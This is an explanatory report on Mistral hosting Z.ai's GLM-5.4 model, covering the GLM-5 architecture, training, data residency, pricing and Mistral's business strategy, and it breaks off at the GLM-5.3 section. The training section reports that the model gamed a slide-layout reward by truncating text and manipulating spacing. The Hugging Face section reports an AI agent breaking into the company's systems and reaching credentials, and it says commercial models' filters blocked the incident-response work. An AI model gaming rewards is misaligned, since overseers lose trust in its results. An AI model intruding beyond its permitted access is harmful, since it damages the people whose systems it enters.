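# GLM-5.4 on Mistral Cloud

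## The announcement and the terms needed to follow it

On 2 December 2026, the French AI company Mistral announced that it had begun selling access to GLM-5.4 through its cloud service. GLM-5.4 is a language model made by the Chinese company Z.ai for programming and other work that takes many steps. Mistral runs it on servers in Europe, alongside its own models. The model accepts text and images, such as a screenshot of an app or a diagram of a software system. It can take in up to a million tokens at once, about as much text as eight novels, and write up to 128,000 in reply. It runs some of its layers twice for each token, a design that Z.ai calls the Loop Transformer.

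Mistral advertised the launch as a "day zero" release. Z.ai opened its own general service for the model on the same day, at the previous version's price, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). The model was nine days old by then, and subscribers to Z.ai's Coding Plan for programmers had had access since 23 November.

### Mistral and Z.ai

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, trains language models and releases many of them for download. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion from investors led by Samsung Electronics, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The previous round, a year earlier, had valued it at €11.7 billion, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026). One of the co-leading investors was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that Europe's largest technology companies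 would not have to raise money abroad. These sums reflect what investors expect of Mistral rather than its sales. Mistral operates in 20 countries and has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the bank HSBC, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

The company also sells computing capacity. Most of its customers run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts, according to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, but some want capacity that Mistral operates for them. It plans to build up to one gigawatt of this capacity by 2030, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In August 2026 it began offering other companies' models on this infrastructure, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. TechCentral.ie's *Mistral to host external models, GLM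 first* (2026) described this as a move from pure model maker to infrastructure supplier.

Z.ai used to be called Zhipu AI, and much of the press still uses that name. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, where SenseTime, an image-recognition company, listed in 2021. The headline of Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, an article on a site where developers share models, calls Z.ai China's first public AI company, which is true only if one leaves out older firms such as SenseTime. Z.ai sells access to its models by subscription and by usage, and regularly publishes their weights as well. GLM-5.4 was its fifth flagship release in ten months.

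### Parameters, tokens and the other basic terms

A model's parameters, also called its weights, are the numbers it learns in training. A straight line, *y = ax + b*, has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and fitting the line to a set of points means finding good values for both. A language model works on the same principle but has far more parameters. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion, as Maier notes in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (2026).

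Mistral's announcement gives the same number but labels it "750B Active Parameters", which is almost certainly a mistake. Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process each token, and in the GLM-5 family they make up a small share of the total. GLM-5, on which GLM-5.4 builds, has 744 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion of them per token, according to TechBriefly (2026). The difference matters to anyone planning to run the model because the total determines how much memory it needs, while the active share largely determines how much computation each token takes.

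A model has open weights if its maker publishes these numbers for download. Mistral released one such model, Mistral Small 4, in March 2026. Its licence lets a shop, for example, train the model further on its own sales data and keep the result, free of charge, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained. Customers of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, can send it questions and get answers but cannot download the weights. Open weights can still come with conditions, and Z.ai attached its own licence to GLM-5.3, the previous version. The weights may also be published after the model is released. When the programmer Simon Willison tried GLM-5.4 on 23 November, Z.ai had not yet published the weights. It said it would do so after "necessary safety hardening", as Willison (2026) reported in *GLM-5.4*.

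Models read and write in tokens, which are chunks of text a few characters long. A common word such as "house" is usually a single token, while "tokenisation" may split into two or three. Models also convert images into tokens. Providers bill by the number of tokens, and Mistral charges separately for input and output tokens.

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. The instructions, the documents, the conversation so far and the model's own output all have to fit into it. If a contract is longer than the window, the user has to cut it or feed it in piece by piece. A token of English is about three quarters of a word, so a million tokens come to about 750,000 words, or 1,500 pages at 500 words a page. At ten tokens per line of code, a million tokens hold about 100,000 lines, enough for an entire medium-sized program. Both conversions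 are rough, and the one for code varies a good deal with the programming language.

Z.ai has only recently offered a window of this size. The GLM-5 version released for testing in February accepted 200,000 tokens. Z.ai's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, presents GLM-5.2 as the first of the line to work reliably at a million. The window size is the maximum input the model accepts, and doesn't measure how well the model uses page 900 of a 1,500-page input.

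Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Most customers buy it through an API (application programming interface), an internet address where a program sends requests and gets replies. For example, an accounting program could send Mistral an image of an invoice with an instruction to list the amounts due. The request would name the model as "zai-glm-5-4", and the list would come back as text. The accounting firm would need no special hardware, but it would have to send the invoice outside its own systems.

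A model in thinking mode writes out its reasoning before it answers. If asked how many days lie between 23 November and 2 December, it might first write that November has 30 days, then add seven and two, and then answer "nine". This reasoning often improves answers to hard questions, but generating the extra tokens takes time, and the customer usually pays for them. Many models therefore let the user set the amount of effort. Willison ran GLM-5.4 at low, high and maximum effort.

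A coding agent is a model that uses tools to work on software in many steps. Given a bug report, it searches the program for the faulty part, changes a few lines, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The software around the model carries out each action and adds the result to the context window, so long sessions need a large one. In a demonstration of GLM-5.1, Z.ai asked the model to build a complete Linux desktop that would run in a web browser, and gave it no code to start from. After each round, the model reviewed what it had built and chose what to add or improve. After eight hours it had produced a working desktop with a file browser, a text editor and games, according to a report in The Decoder based on Z.ai's own account. Z.ai chose the demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such sessions succeed, but it does illustrate the kind of work that Z.ai and Mistral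 are selling GLM-5.4 for.

### Three ways to use an open-weight model, and who sees the data

A customer can use an open-weight model through its maker, through another company that hosts it, or on their own machines. The choice affects who receives the text, but the model is the same each time if nobody alters the weights. Mistral's documentation for GLM-5.2, *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026), for example, specifies that the company serves the model without modifications.

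A programmer who buys GLM-5.4 from Z.ai sends Z.ai every prompt and any code the agent reads. Z.ai's terms and the law that applies to Z.ai govern what happens to this material.

When Mistral hosts GLM-5.4, prompts go to Mistral. Z.ai, which made the model, does not need to receive anything, because the weights are a file of numbers that Mistral can run on its own hardware without a connection to Z.ai. Mistral's machines have to process the text to produce an answer, but under its "zero data retention" offer, Mistral commits not to store inputs and outputs afterwards. Customers can also have their requests processed in the EU, though Mistral allows limited transfers to subcontractors elsewhere.

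Data can stay in China even if the customer chooses another host. Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, put GLM-5.4 on its platform on the same day as Mistral, the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in *GLM-5.4正式上线火山方舟* (2026). The customer also has to know who the host is. In February OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, offered GLM-5 for free under the name "Pony Alpha" without disclosing whose model it was. Users put more than 40 billion tokens through it on the first day, according to Hugging Face.

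Running the model on one's own machines is the most private arrangement, since neither the maker nor any host receives the text, but it is also the most demanding. Mistral Small 4 needs at least four of Nvidia's H100 cards, which are processors for data centres. A model with 750 billion parameters takes up 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would require ten cards, and the text in the context window would need further memory. Z.ai's model page for *GLM-5.3* offers the weights for download with instructions for running them, so a company with enough hardware can run that model itself. GLM-5.4 could not yet be run this way on 23 November.

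Even then, privacy depends on the rest of the setup. A company that rents its machines from a cloud provider still has to trust that provider. An agent with a web-search tool also sends its queries to a search company, wherever the model runs.

### Main events, February to December 2026

- 6 February: OpenRouter offers GLM-5 for anonymous testing as "Pony Alpha".
- February: Z.ai releases GLM-5 and describes it in a technical report, *GLM-5* (2026).
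- 7 April: Z.ai releases GLM-5.1, a further-trained version that can work on one task for up to eight hours.
- Mid-June: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, with a context window of a million tokens.
- 11 August: Mistral opens its cloud to other companies' models and starts with GLM-5.2.
- August to October: Z.ai brings out GLM-5.3 and, after a delay, its weights, under a new licence.
- 8 September: Mistral announces its €3 billion funding round.
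- 29 September: Mistral retires GLM-5.2 for new projects and points customers to GLM-5.3.
- 23 November: GLM-5.4 reaches Coding Plan subscribers, as TechNode reported in *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).
- 2 December: Z.ai opens GLM-5.4 to all API customers, and Mistral and Volcano Engine begin to host it.

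## The GLM-5 base model, February to June 2026

GLM-5.4 descends from GLM-5. The technical report *GLM-5*, written by Z.ai and Tsinghua University, describes the network's dimensions and training. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 kept most of the design. All these models process each token using only a small part of the network and a small part of the preceding text.

### How the model processes a token

GLM-5 generates text one token at a time. It converts the latest token into a vector of 6,144 numbers, which passes through 78 layers. Each layer changes the vector in two steps. The attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step then processes the result without further input from other tokens.

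Suppose a coding agent is writing a line that calls a function defined 3,000 lines further up. To fill in the right arguments, the model needs information from the definition, and attention supplies it. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, all of them vectors. It compares the query of the current token *t* with the key of each token *s* up to that point, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values:

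aₜₛ = exp(λ qₜ·kₛ) / Σᵣ exp(λ qₜ·kᵣ)

oₜ = Σₛ aₜₛ vₛ

The dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the products, λ is a constant, and *r* runs over all tokens up to *t*. If the tokens of the function's definition have a combined weight of 0.9, their values make up most of the output oₜ. Each layer of GLM-5 does this in 64 parallel "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values.

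The feed-forward step differs between layers. In the first three, every token passes through the same network. The other 75 layers are mixtures of experts. Each contains 256 smaller networks, the experts, and a router that scores them for the token at hand. The token goes to the eight experts with the highest scores and to one shared expert that processes every token. For an input vector x, the result is

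y = E₀(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where E₀ is the shared expert, the sum covers the eight chosen experts, and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives to expert *i*. The choice is made afresh in each layer. Later versions kept the same arrangement, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, a page by a firm that studies AI hardware.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into 154,880 scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, and turns these into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To save time, an extra layer drafts several tokens ahead, and the main network checks them together. With four drafting steps, GLM-5 advanced by an average of 2.76 tokens per check on Z.ai's private prompts, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from another Chinese company.

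### Why 744 billion parameters become 40 billion

Nearly all of the difference between GLM-5's total and active parameters comes from the experts, and the dimensions in the technical report are enough to check this. An expert of the usual design has three matrices of 6,144 by 2,048 numbers, or about 37.7 million parameters. With 257 experts in each of 75 layers, this comes to

75 × 257 × 37.7 million ≈ 728 billion.

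Each token uses only nine experts per layer, which together have about 25 billion parameters. Every token also uses all of the attention steps and the first three layers, which add about 14 billion, bringing the total close to the published 40 billion. The unused experts still have to be in memory because the next token may use them.

GLM-4.5, the previous base model, had 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active. For GLM-5, Z.ai doubled the total but increased the number of active parameters by only a quarter. SemiAnalysis counts 753 billion parameters in the published file of GLM-5.2. The drafting layer has about 10 billion parameters and probably explains the gap between this count and the total in the technical report, although the report states that its total already includes that layer.

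### Sparse attention

Full attention compares each token with all the tokens before it. A text of *L* tokens has about *L*²/2 of these pairs, so doubling the length quadruples the work. GLM-5 avoids most of this work with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). In each layer, a small component called the indexer estimates which earlier tokens matter, and the attention step then uses only those.

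The indexer has its own small queries and keys. Its score for an earlier token *s*, seen from the current token *t*, is

Iₜₛ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ ReLU(qₜⱼ·kₛ)

The sum runs over the indexer's heads (32 in GLM-5). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and wₜⱼ is the weight of head *j* for the current token. All the heads share a single indexer key for each earlier token, as *AttentionIndex* (2026) explains. In GLM-5 this key has 128 numbers. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and applies the attention formula only to them, so at the 100,000th token it attends to about 2% of the earlier tokens.

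The main attention work now grows with *L* × 2,048 instead of *L*². The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so its work remains proportional to *L*² for reading a whole prompt and to *L* for writing each new token (*ADIndex*, 2026). The design saves computation overall because the indexer needs only 32 × 128 = 4,096 multiplications per pair of tokens, while the main attention needs about 70,000 when writing new tokens. Z.ai says the design reduces attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for long sequences.

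Z.ai added the method to a model it had already trained with full attention. It first trained the indexer for 1,000 steps, then trained the model with sparse attention on 20 billion tokens, compared with the 944 billion DeepSeek had used for its own model. The indexer can select any earlier token, which is why the technical report calls the result "lossless by construction". That is an overstatement, because a layer still ignores everything outside its 2,048 selected tokens. In Z.ai's tests at 128,000 tokens, the sparse version scored higher than the original at answering questions about a passage (86.0 against 79.7) but lower on HotpotQA, which requires combining information from several documents (63.0 against 66.3).

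The alternatives Z.ai tried did clearly worse. One restricted half of the layers to the latest 4,096 tokens. On a smaller model with 9 billion parameters, this cut the score on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, from 75.3 to 44.9 at 128,000 tokens. Using a search to choose which layers to restrict brought the score back up to 69.6.

### From 4,000 tokens to a million

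Z.ai trained GLM-5 on progressively longer texts, starting with sequences of about 4,000 tokens. In what it calls mid-training, Z.ai then trained the model on a trillion tokens in sequences of up to 32,000, another 500 billion in sequences of up to 128,000, and 50 billion in sequences of up to 200,000. The long texts included books, papers, records of agents at work, and code files joined with related bug reports and changes. Z.ai also interleaved similar documents to create texts in which related passages were far apart. The last stage improved results even on texts under 128,000 tokens.

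GLM-5.1 kept the window of 200,000 tokens. GLM-5.2 extended it to 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰. Part of the change concerned how the model represents position. It rotates pairs of numbers in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on where the token stands. For pair *i* of a token at position *m*, the angle is

m × θ^(−2i/d)

where *d* is the count of numbers rotated, 64 in this model. Z.ai raised θ from one million to eight million, according to SemiAnalysis. This slows most of the rotations, so that the angles at distant positions stay closer to those the model knows from shorter texts.

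It is unknown how much training GLM-5.2 received at full length. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Z.ai has not disclosed the data and methods specific to this version.

At this length, the indexer requires more computation than any other part of the model. The estimates below use the published dimensions and are for generating one token at the end of a full window.

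| Part of the work | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|
| All active parameters | 40 billion |
| Full attention, for comparison | 5,700 billion |
| Sparse attention to 2,048 tokens | 11 billion |
| Indexer in all 78 layers | 335 billion |
| Indexer in one layer out of four | 84 billion |

The last line shows the arrangement in GLM-5.2, which Z.ai calls IndexShare. One layer runs the indexer, and the next three reuse its list of selected tokens but compute their own attention weights for them. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.2-FP8* reports 2.9 times less computation per token at a million tokens. The table gives the same ratio, with 386 billion multiplications when every layer has an indexer and 135 billion with IndexShare.

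Sharing works because neighbouring layers tend to choose the same tokens. *IndexCache* (2026), a study of the same idea, found that their selections overlapped by 70% to 100%, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes. Raschka also warns against reading the 2.9 figure as a gain in speed, since moving data and scheduling requests take time. In *IndexCache*, a model with 30 billion parameters that kept a quarter of its indexers read prompts of 200,000 tokens up to 1.8 times faster and wrote up to 1.5 times faster.

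### The key-value cache

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same while the model writes, so it stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. The cache grows with each token and has to stay available for the whole session. Sparse attention doesn't shrink the cache, because a token that the indexer skips now may be among the 2,048 it selects later.

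GLM-5 reduces the problem by compression. It stores one vector of 512 numbers per token and layer, from which all 64 heads derive their keys and values, and 64 more numbers for the position. At two bytes per number, a full window takes

1,048,576 tokens × 78 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 94 gigabytes.

Without compression, each head would need 256 numbers for its key and 256 for its value, and the cache would take up about 5,400 gigabytes. A common alternative, sharing keys and values within groups of heads, would take up about 335 gigabytes in the version Z.ai tested.

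The indexer's keys add about 5 gigabytes, since IndexShare limits them to about a quarter of the layers. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compress these keys across layers, tested on GLM-5, but the main cache is the larger problem. One session at full length needs about 100 gigabytes, more than the 80 on an H100 card.

Storing each number in one byte halves this, at some risk to accuracy. Even then, a server with eight of Nvidia's larger H200 cards, which have 141 gigabytes each, could hold at most seven such sessions. The weights would take up 753 of its 1,128 gigabytes, and each session would need about 50 of the rest. A host can serve many more customers if their sessions are short, because the same cache takes about 1.5 gigabytes at 32,768 tokens. GLM-5.4 also runs some of its layers twice, which raises the question of what to store for each pass.

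### How Z.ai trained GLM-5

Z.ai trained the base model on 28.5 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and science. It also collected about 10 million reported software problems, each paired with the change that addressed it. Z.ai then trained the model on example conversations, reasoning and agent sessions. When an agent made a mistake and corrected it, Z.ai left the mistake in the text but did not train the model to reproduce it.

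The next stages used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens what worked. For reasoning problems, the model made 32 attempts at each task. The training compared every attempt with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and std is the standard deviation. If eight of the 32 attempts succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Each success gets a higher value when fewer attempts succeed.

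The fast routine that sparse attention first used to pick the top 2,048 tokens did not always return the same selection for the same scores, which caused the model's performance to collapse after a few training steps. Z.ai switched to a slightly slower routine that always gives the same result.

To train the model for agent work, Z.ai built more than 10,000 programming tasks from real projects, with tests to check the results. Some attempts at these tasks took far longer than others, and waiting for the slowest would have left processors idle. Z.ai therefore generated attempts on one set of processors and updated the model on another, and it discarded attempts started with a version that was too old. After a round of training for general conversation, Z.ai used earlier versions of the model as teachers to restore skills that had weakened during training.

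The rewards did not always produce what Z.ai wanted. When Z.ai trained the model to make slides, the model learned to meet the layout rules by cutting off overlong text and manipulating the spacing. Z.ai closed these loopholes by changing the software that displayed the slides.

### The results in February

GLM-5 solved 77.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from public software projects. Its predecessor, GLM-4.7, had solved 73.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9%. GLM-5 was the first open-weight model to reach 50 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

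The same technical report gives results for SWE-rebench, which uses newly collected bug reports that a model is less likely to have seen in training. GLM-5 solved 42.1% of these and GLM-4.7 solved 41.3%, a difference within the margin of error. With five attempts per task, GLM-5 solved 50.0% and GLM-4.7 solved 56.3%. These results give little sign of progress over GLM-4.7, though Z.ai presents the test as evidence that GLM-5 handles new problems well.

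In Z.ai's own tests, the model also had difficulty finishing whole jobs. When it built websites with the React framework, it met 71.0% of the individual requirements, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5, but only 34.6% of its websites met all of them, compared with 39.7% of Claude's. In chains of dependent programming tasks, where an early mistake could break later steps, GLM-5 completed 52.3% of the steps and Claude 61.6%.

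### What GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 changed

GLM-5.1 came from further training for long tasks. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, earlier models tended to make quick gains with familiar techniques and then stall, even when given more time. The documentation page *GLM-5.1* describes a session in which the new model made 655 rounds of changes to a database and raised the database's speed to 6.9 times that of the first production version. Z.ai chose this example, as it did the Linux desktop example.

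GLM-5.2 added the longer context window, IndexShare and a choice of two thinking-effort levels. It also improved token drafting. In Z.ai's tests, the average number of drafted tokens accepted per check rose from 4.56 to 5.47. The model card compares GLM-5.2's results with those of GLM-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

| Test | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.5 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
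| SWE-bench Pro (harder bug reports) | 58.4 | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| SWE-Marathon (very long software projects) | 1.0 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 31.0 | 40.5 | 49.8 |

An outside company, Abundant AI, ran SWE-Marathon with the full million-token window. GLM-5.2 improved most on long programming tasks, but its SWE-Marathon score was still half of Claude's. The figures for the last test are not quite comparable because Claude also answered questions that included images.

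GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on Artificial Analysis's index, the highest of any open-weight model at the time, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. GLM-5 scored one point lower on an older version of the index, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run the model commercially.

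## Mistral opens its cloud to other companies' models, August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Mistral announced that it would sell access to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model's MIT licence allowed Mistral to do this without paying Z.ai. Until then, Mistral had run only its own models on its platform, according to Techzine's *Mistral to host external models, Chinese Z.ai to be first*.

Mistral announced three other offers on the same day. Customers could choose whether it processed their requests in Europe or the US. They could pay more for priority at busy times, with an uptime guarantee. Large companies could commit years ahead to computing capacity that Mistral had not yet built. Mistral AI (2026) presented all of this as "AI sovereignty", meaning that customers control the models they use, where those models run and the computing capacity behind them.

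### A request through the European endpoint

Suppose a programmer at a German insurer asks GLM-5.2 to find a fault in the claims software. Her coding agent sends the instruction and some of the code to an API address, which determines where Mistral runs the model. Mistral doesn't commit to a particular location for the default global address. The European and American regional endpoints cost 10% more.

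A request to the European endpoint goes to a data centre in the EU or in an EFTA country (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland), according to Mistral AI's *Regional inference*. The insurer's code could therefore go to Zurich, even though Mistral calls this the EU endpoint. That rarely matters under European data protection law, which treats these countries as safe destinations, but it would matter if the insurer had promised its clients to keep their data inside the EU.

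The model often outputs a tool request, for example to run a test, and the insurer's own software carries it out. The regional endpoints support only this kind of tool use, known as function calling. They don't offer file storage, batch jobs or the agents that Mistral runs on its own servers, and Mistral's regional guarantee doesn't cover any workload that depends on an unsupported feature. A coding agent on the programmer's computer can work within these limits because it keeps the files itself and sends the relevant passages with each request.

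Some information may still leave the region. Mistral may handle account settings, API keys, billing and usage analytics elsewhere, and it allows "limited, safeguarded transfers" to sub-processors, the subcontractors that handle data on its behalf. By accepting Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the insurer gives Mistral general permission to appoint sub-processors and to send personal data outside the European Economic Area. These transfers require either a destination whose data protection the European Commission considers adequate or safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. Mistral remains liable if a sub-processor fails to protect the data.

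Mistral lists its sub-processors in its Trust Center, a website for security and privacy documents, and customers can subscribe to email alerts, according to Mistral AI's *Who are your subprocessors, and how can I stay updated on changes?* The insurer has ten days to object to a new sub-processor, and only on data protection grounds. If the two sides can't agree, Mistral may end the contract or the affected service, so the insurer could lose its access by objecting.

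The alerts also don't cover changes to where an existing sub-processor handles data. Mistral had listed only Ireland as the place where it handled personal data on Google's cloud, but in February 2025 it added the US. It also stopped promising to notify customers of "any changes" to the list, limiting notice to when it added or replaced a sub-processor. Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*, pointed out that customers would no longer hear about a change like the one Mistral had just made. The addendum in force since March 2026 still limits the automatic emails to additions and replacements. The regional endpoints fix where the model runs, which solves part of the problem, but the insurer still has to check the list to see where the sub-processors work.

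Mistral advises customers to log the address, model, time and identifier of each regional request. The log shows which endpoint the insurer called, but not where the processing took place. To establish the location, the insurer has to rely on Mistral's documents or, if these aren't enough, on an audit. The addendum allows one on-site audit a year, with 90 days' notice and at the customer's expense.

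### What Mistral stores afterwards

Choosing a region doesn't affect how long Mistral keeps the data. By default, Mistral stores API prompts and replies for 30 days to check for abuse, according to ConductAtlas' *Data Retention*, a summary of Mistral's privacy policy. The insurer can apply for zero data retention, but it has to give a legitimate reason and Mistral may refuse, according to Mistral AI's *Zero data retention*.

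The zero data retention commitment covers ordinary API calls, in which the service doesn't need to store anything after it replies. It doesn't cover models in public preview or products that need to store data, such as Mistral's chat application. It also excludes the request records that a customer sends to Mistral's monitoring tool, so a company with zero data retention could still have its prompts stored if a developer switched on monitoring.

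| Data | With the European endpoint | With zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies in ordinary API calls | Processed in the EU or EFTA, with limited transfers to sub-processors | Not stored after the reply |
| Account, billing and usage data | May be handled elsewhere | Outside the commitment |
| Uploaded files, batch jobs, agents run by Mistral | Not available | Outside the commitment |

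Mistral may train its models on a customer's data unless the customer has opted out or uses a product that is opted out by default. Customers can opt out without having zero data retention.

### What priority costs

Mistral's standard service has no uptime guarantee. Priority Tier, which began as a public preview, puts customers' requests ahead of standard traffic when demand is high and costs 1.75 times the list price, according to Mistral AI's *Priority Tier*. Tokens with a list price of €100 would cost €175 on this tier, or €110 with a regional endpoint alone. With both, they would cost €185 if Mistral adds the two surcharges or €192.50 if it multiplies them.

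The documentation lists guaranteed uptime as 99.5%, but Mistral AI's product page, *The frontier AI cloud*, lists it as 99.9%. In a 30-day month, 99.5% allows 3.6 hours of downtime and 99.9% allows about 43 minutes, so a customer would want to check which figure is in the contract. Each customer agrees limits with Mistral for each model. Requests beyond those limits can fall back to the standard queue, and each reply shows which tier handled it.

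Mistral describes itself as the only European AI lab to offer both a choice of region and guaranteed uptime. The claim is narrow because it excludes American cloud companies with data centres in Europe.

### Why Mistral sells a competitor's model

Mistral explained the move by saying that companies now combine several models. A bank might use one to read scanned forms, another to answer routine questions and a third to write software. If each comes from a different provider, the bank has to negotiate and check three contracts. Mistral promised to run other companies' open models on the same infrastructure as its own, with the same regional controls and service commitments. The head of Factory, a company that sells coding agents, said in the announcement that the arrangement made it easier to meet rules on where data may go.

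GLM-5.2 was an obvious first choice for coding. Le Recul, a French site that checks claims about AI, reported in *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois* that the model scored 3.5 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro and cost about a sixth as much for agentic coding. Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, said that everyone loved the model, that its weights were open and that there was no good reason to go without it.

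The press saw a broader change in Mistral's business. TechCentral.ie compared the new offer to Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which sell access to several companies' models through one service. Amazon offers Mistral's own models this way. French Tech Journal argued that few companies can justify using the most expensive model for every step of a task, and that there may be more to gain from becoming the service they use to choose and manage their models.

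Hosting GLM-5.2 makes commercial sense for Mistral because it can charge for the computing whichever model a customer picks, and it didn't have to pay to train this one. If Mistral had refused, customers who wanted the model could have gone to another host and perhaps taken the rest of their business with them. But GLM-5.2 could also draw customers away from Mistral's own models, which Mistral has to pay to develop.

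### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a few weeks before the announcement, Hugging Face found that an AI agent had broken into its systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI then disclosed that two of its models were responsible (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's response attracted even more attention than the break-in because the company had used a Chinese model to investigate it.

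Hugging Face's security team had to work through more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, SC Media reported. The team first tried commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The logs were full of real attack commands, so the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that these filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

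The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure and used it to reconstruct the order of events, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says that this took hours instead of days. Because the model ran in-house, the data never left the company's systems, an advantage that SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) also describes. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

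This is good evidence of demand for open-weight models, though it comes from a company whose business depends on them. It is weaker evidence of demand for Mistral's service. If the team had used GLM-5.2 through Mistral, the attack data and any credentials in it would have left Hugging Face's systems. Mistral also reserves the right to monitor API traffic for abuse, and it could have flagged the logs. Zero data retention turns off this monitoring, but Hugging Face would have needed Mistral's approval for it before the attack. For a company without the hardware to run such a large model, Mistral's version might still be the best available option. Attackers, too, can run open-weight models without a provider's filters.

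### European Compute Units

Hosting large models takes a lot of hardware, and Mistral wants customers to help finance it in advance. Its computing service, Mistral Compute, took on its first outside customers in March 2026. The company aims for 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027 and plans to reach a gigawatt in 2030. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that almost none of this capacity existed in August.

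A company that buys European Compute Units commits to spending on this future capacity. Mistral can use the commitment to raise finance for construction, and the buyer gets several years of access once the data centres are running. Buyers commit for about five years and cannot leave early, according to Lacroix. They gain a place in the queue if computing is scarce, but they risk Mistral building late or computing becoming cheaper elsewhere. Mistral's announcement doesn't give the price per unit or how much each company bought, so outsiders can't judge whether the terms are good.

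The first five buyers were ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. ASML had led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025. Stanciuc notes that an order from an investor is weaker evidence of demand in the open market. The same applies to Caisse des Dépôts, since the French state has political reasons to want a European supplier.

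Microsoft has made a "multibillion-dollar" commitment to expand its own AI capacity in Europe through Mistral, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal*. An American company is therefore helping finance infrastructure that Mistral sells as a way for Europe to control its own AI.

### Criticism and Mistral's answers

Le Recul considered the decision to host GLM-5.2 rational and probably good for business, but objected that it changed the meaning of "sovereign" in the contracts European companies would sign. Mistral was now using that label to sell a model designed by a Chinese company that had been on a US blacklist since January 2025.

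The article also traced Mistral's use of Chinese research back to December 2025. Researchers who compared published configuration files had found that Mistral Large 3, then the company's flagship, used the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. Both models have 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, though Mistral halved the number of experts and doubled their size. Mistral also used its own tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, which suggests that it trained the model from scratch rather than copying DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek had published the design for others to use, and Z.ai also borrowed from DeepSeek when it built GLM-5.

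Lacroix defended GLM-5.2 on its quality and open weights, but did not address what "sovereign" should mean. Mistral's data centres also depend on Nvidia processors, and Lacroix has been frank about Europe's reliance on American chips. In June he said that "there is no equivalent in Europe", Gerut (2026) reported in *‘Getting control where we can’*.

Open weights give Mistral some independence from Z.ai, which cannot switch off a copy of GLM-5.2 running on Mistral's servers. Mistral still depends on Z.ai for newer versions, and it deprecated GLM-5.2 in favour of GLM-5.3 only seven weeks after the announcement.

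## GLM-5.3, August to October 2026: delayed weights and a new licence

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, three days after Mistral began selling access to GLM-5.2, but it held back the new model's weights. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai wanted two more weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

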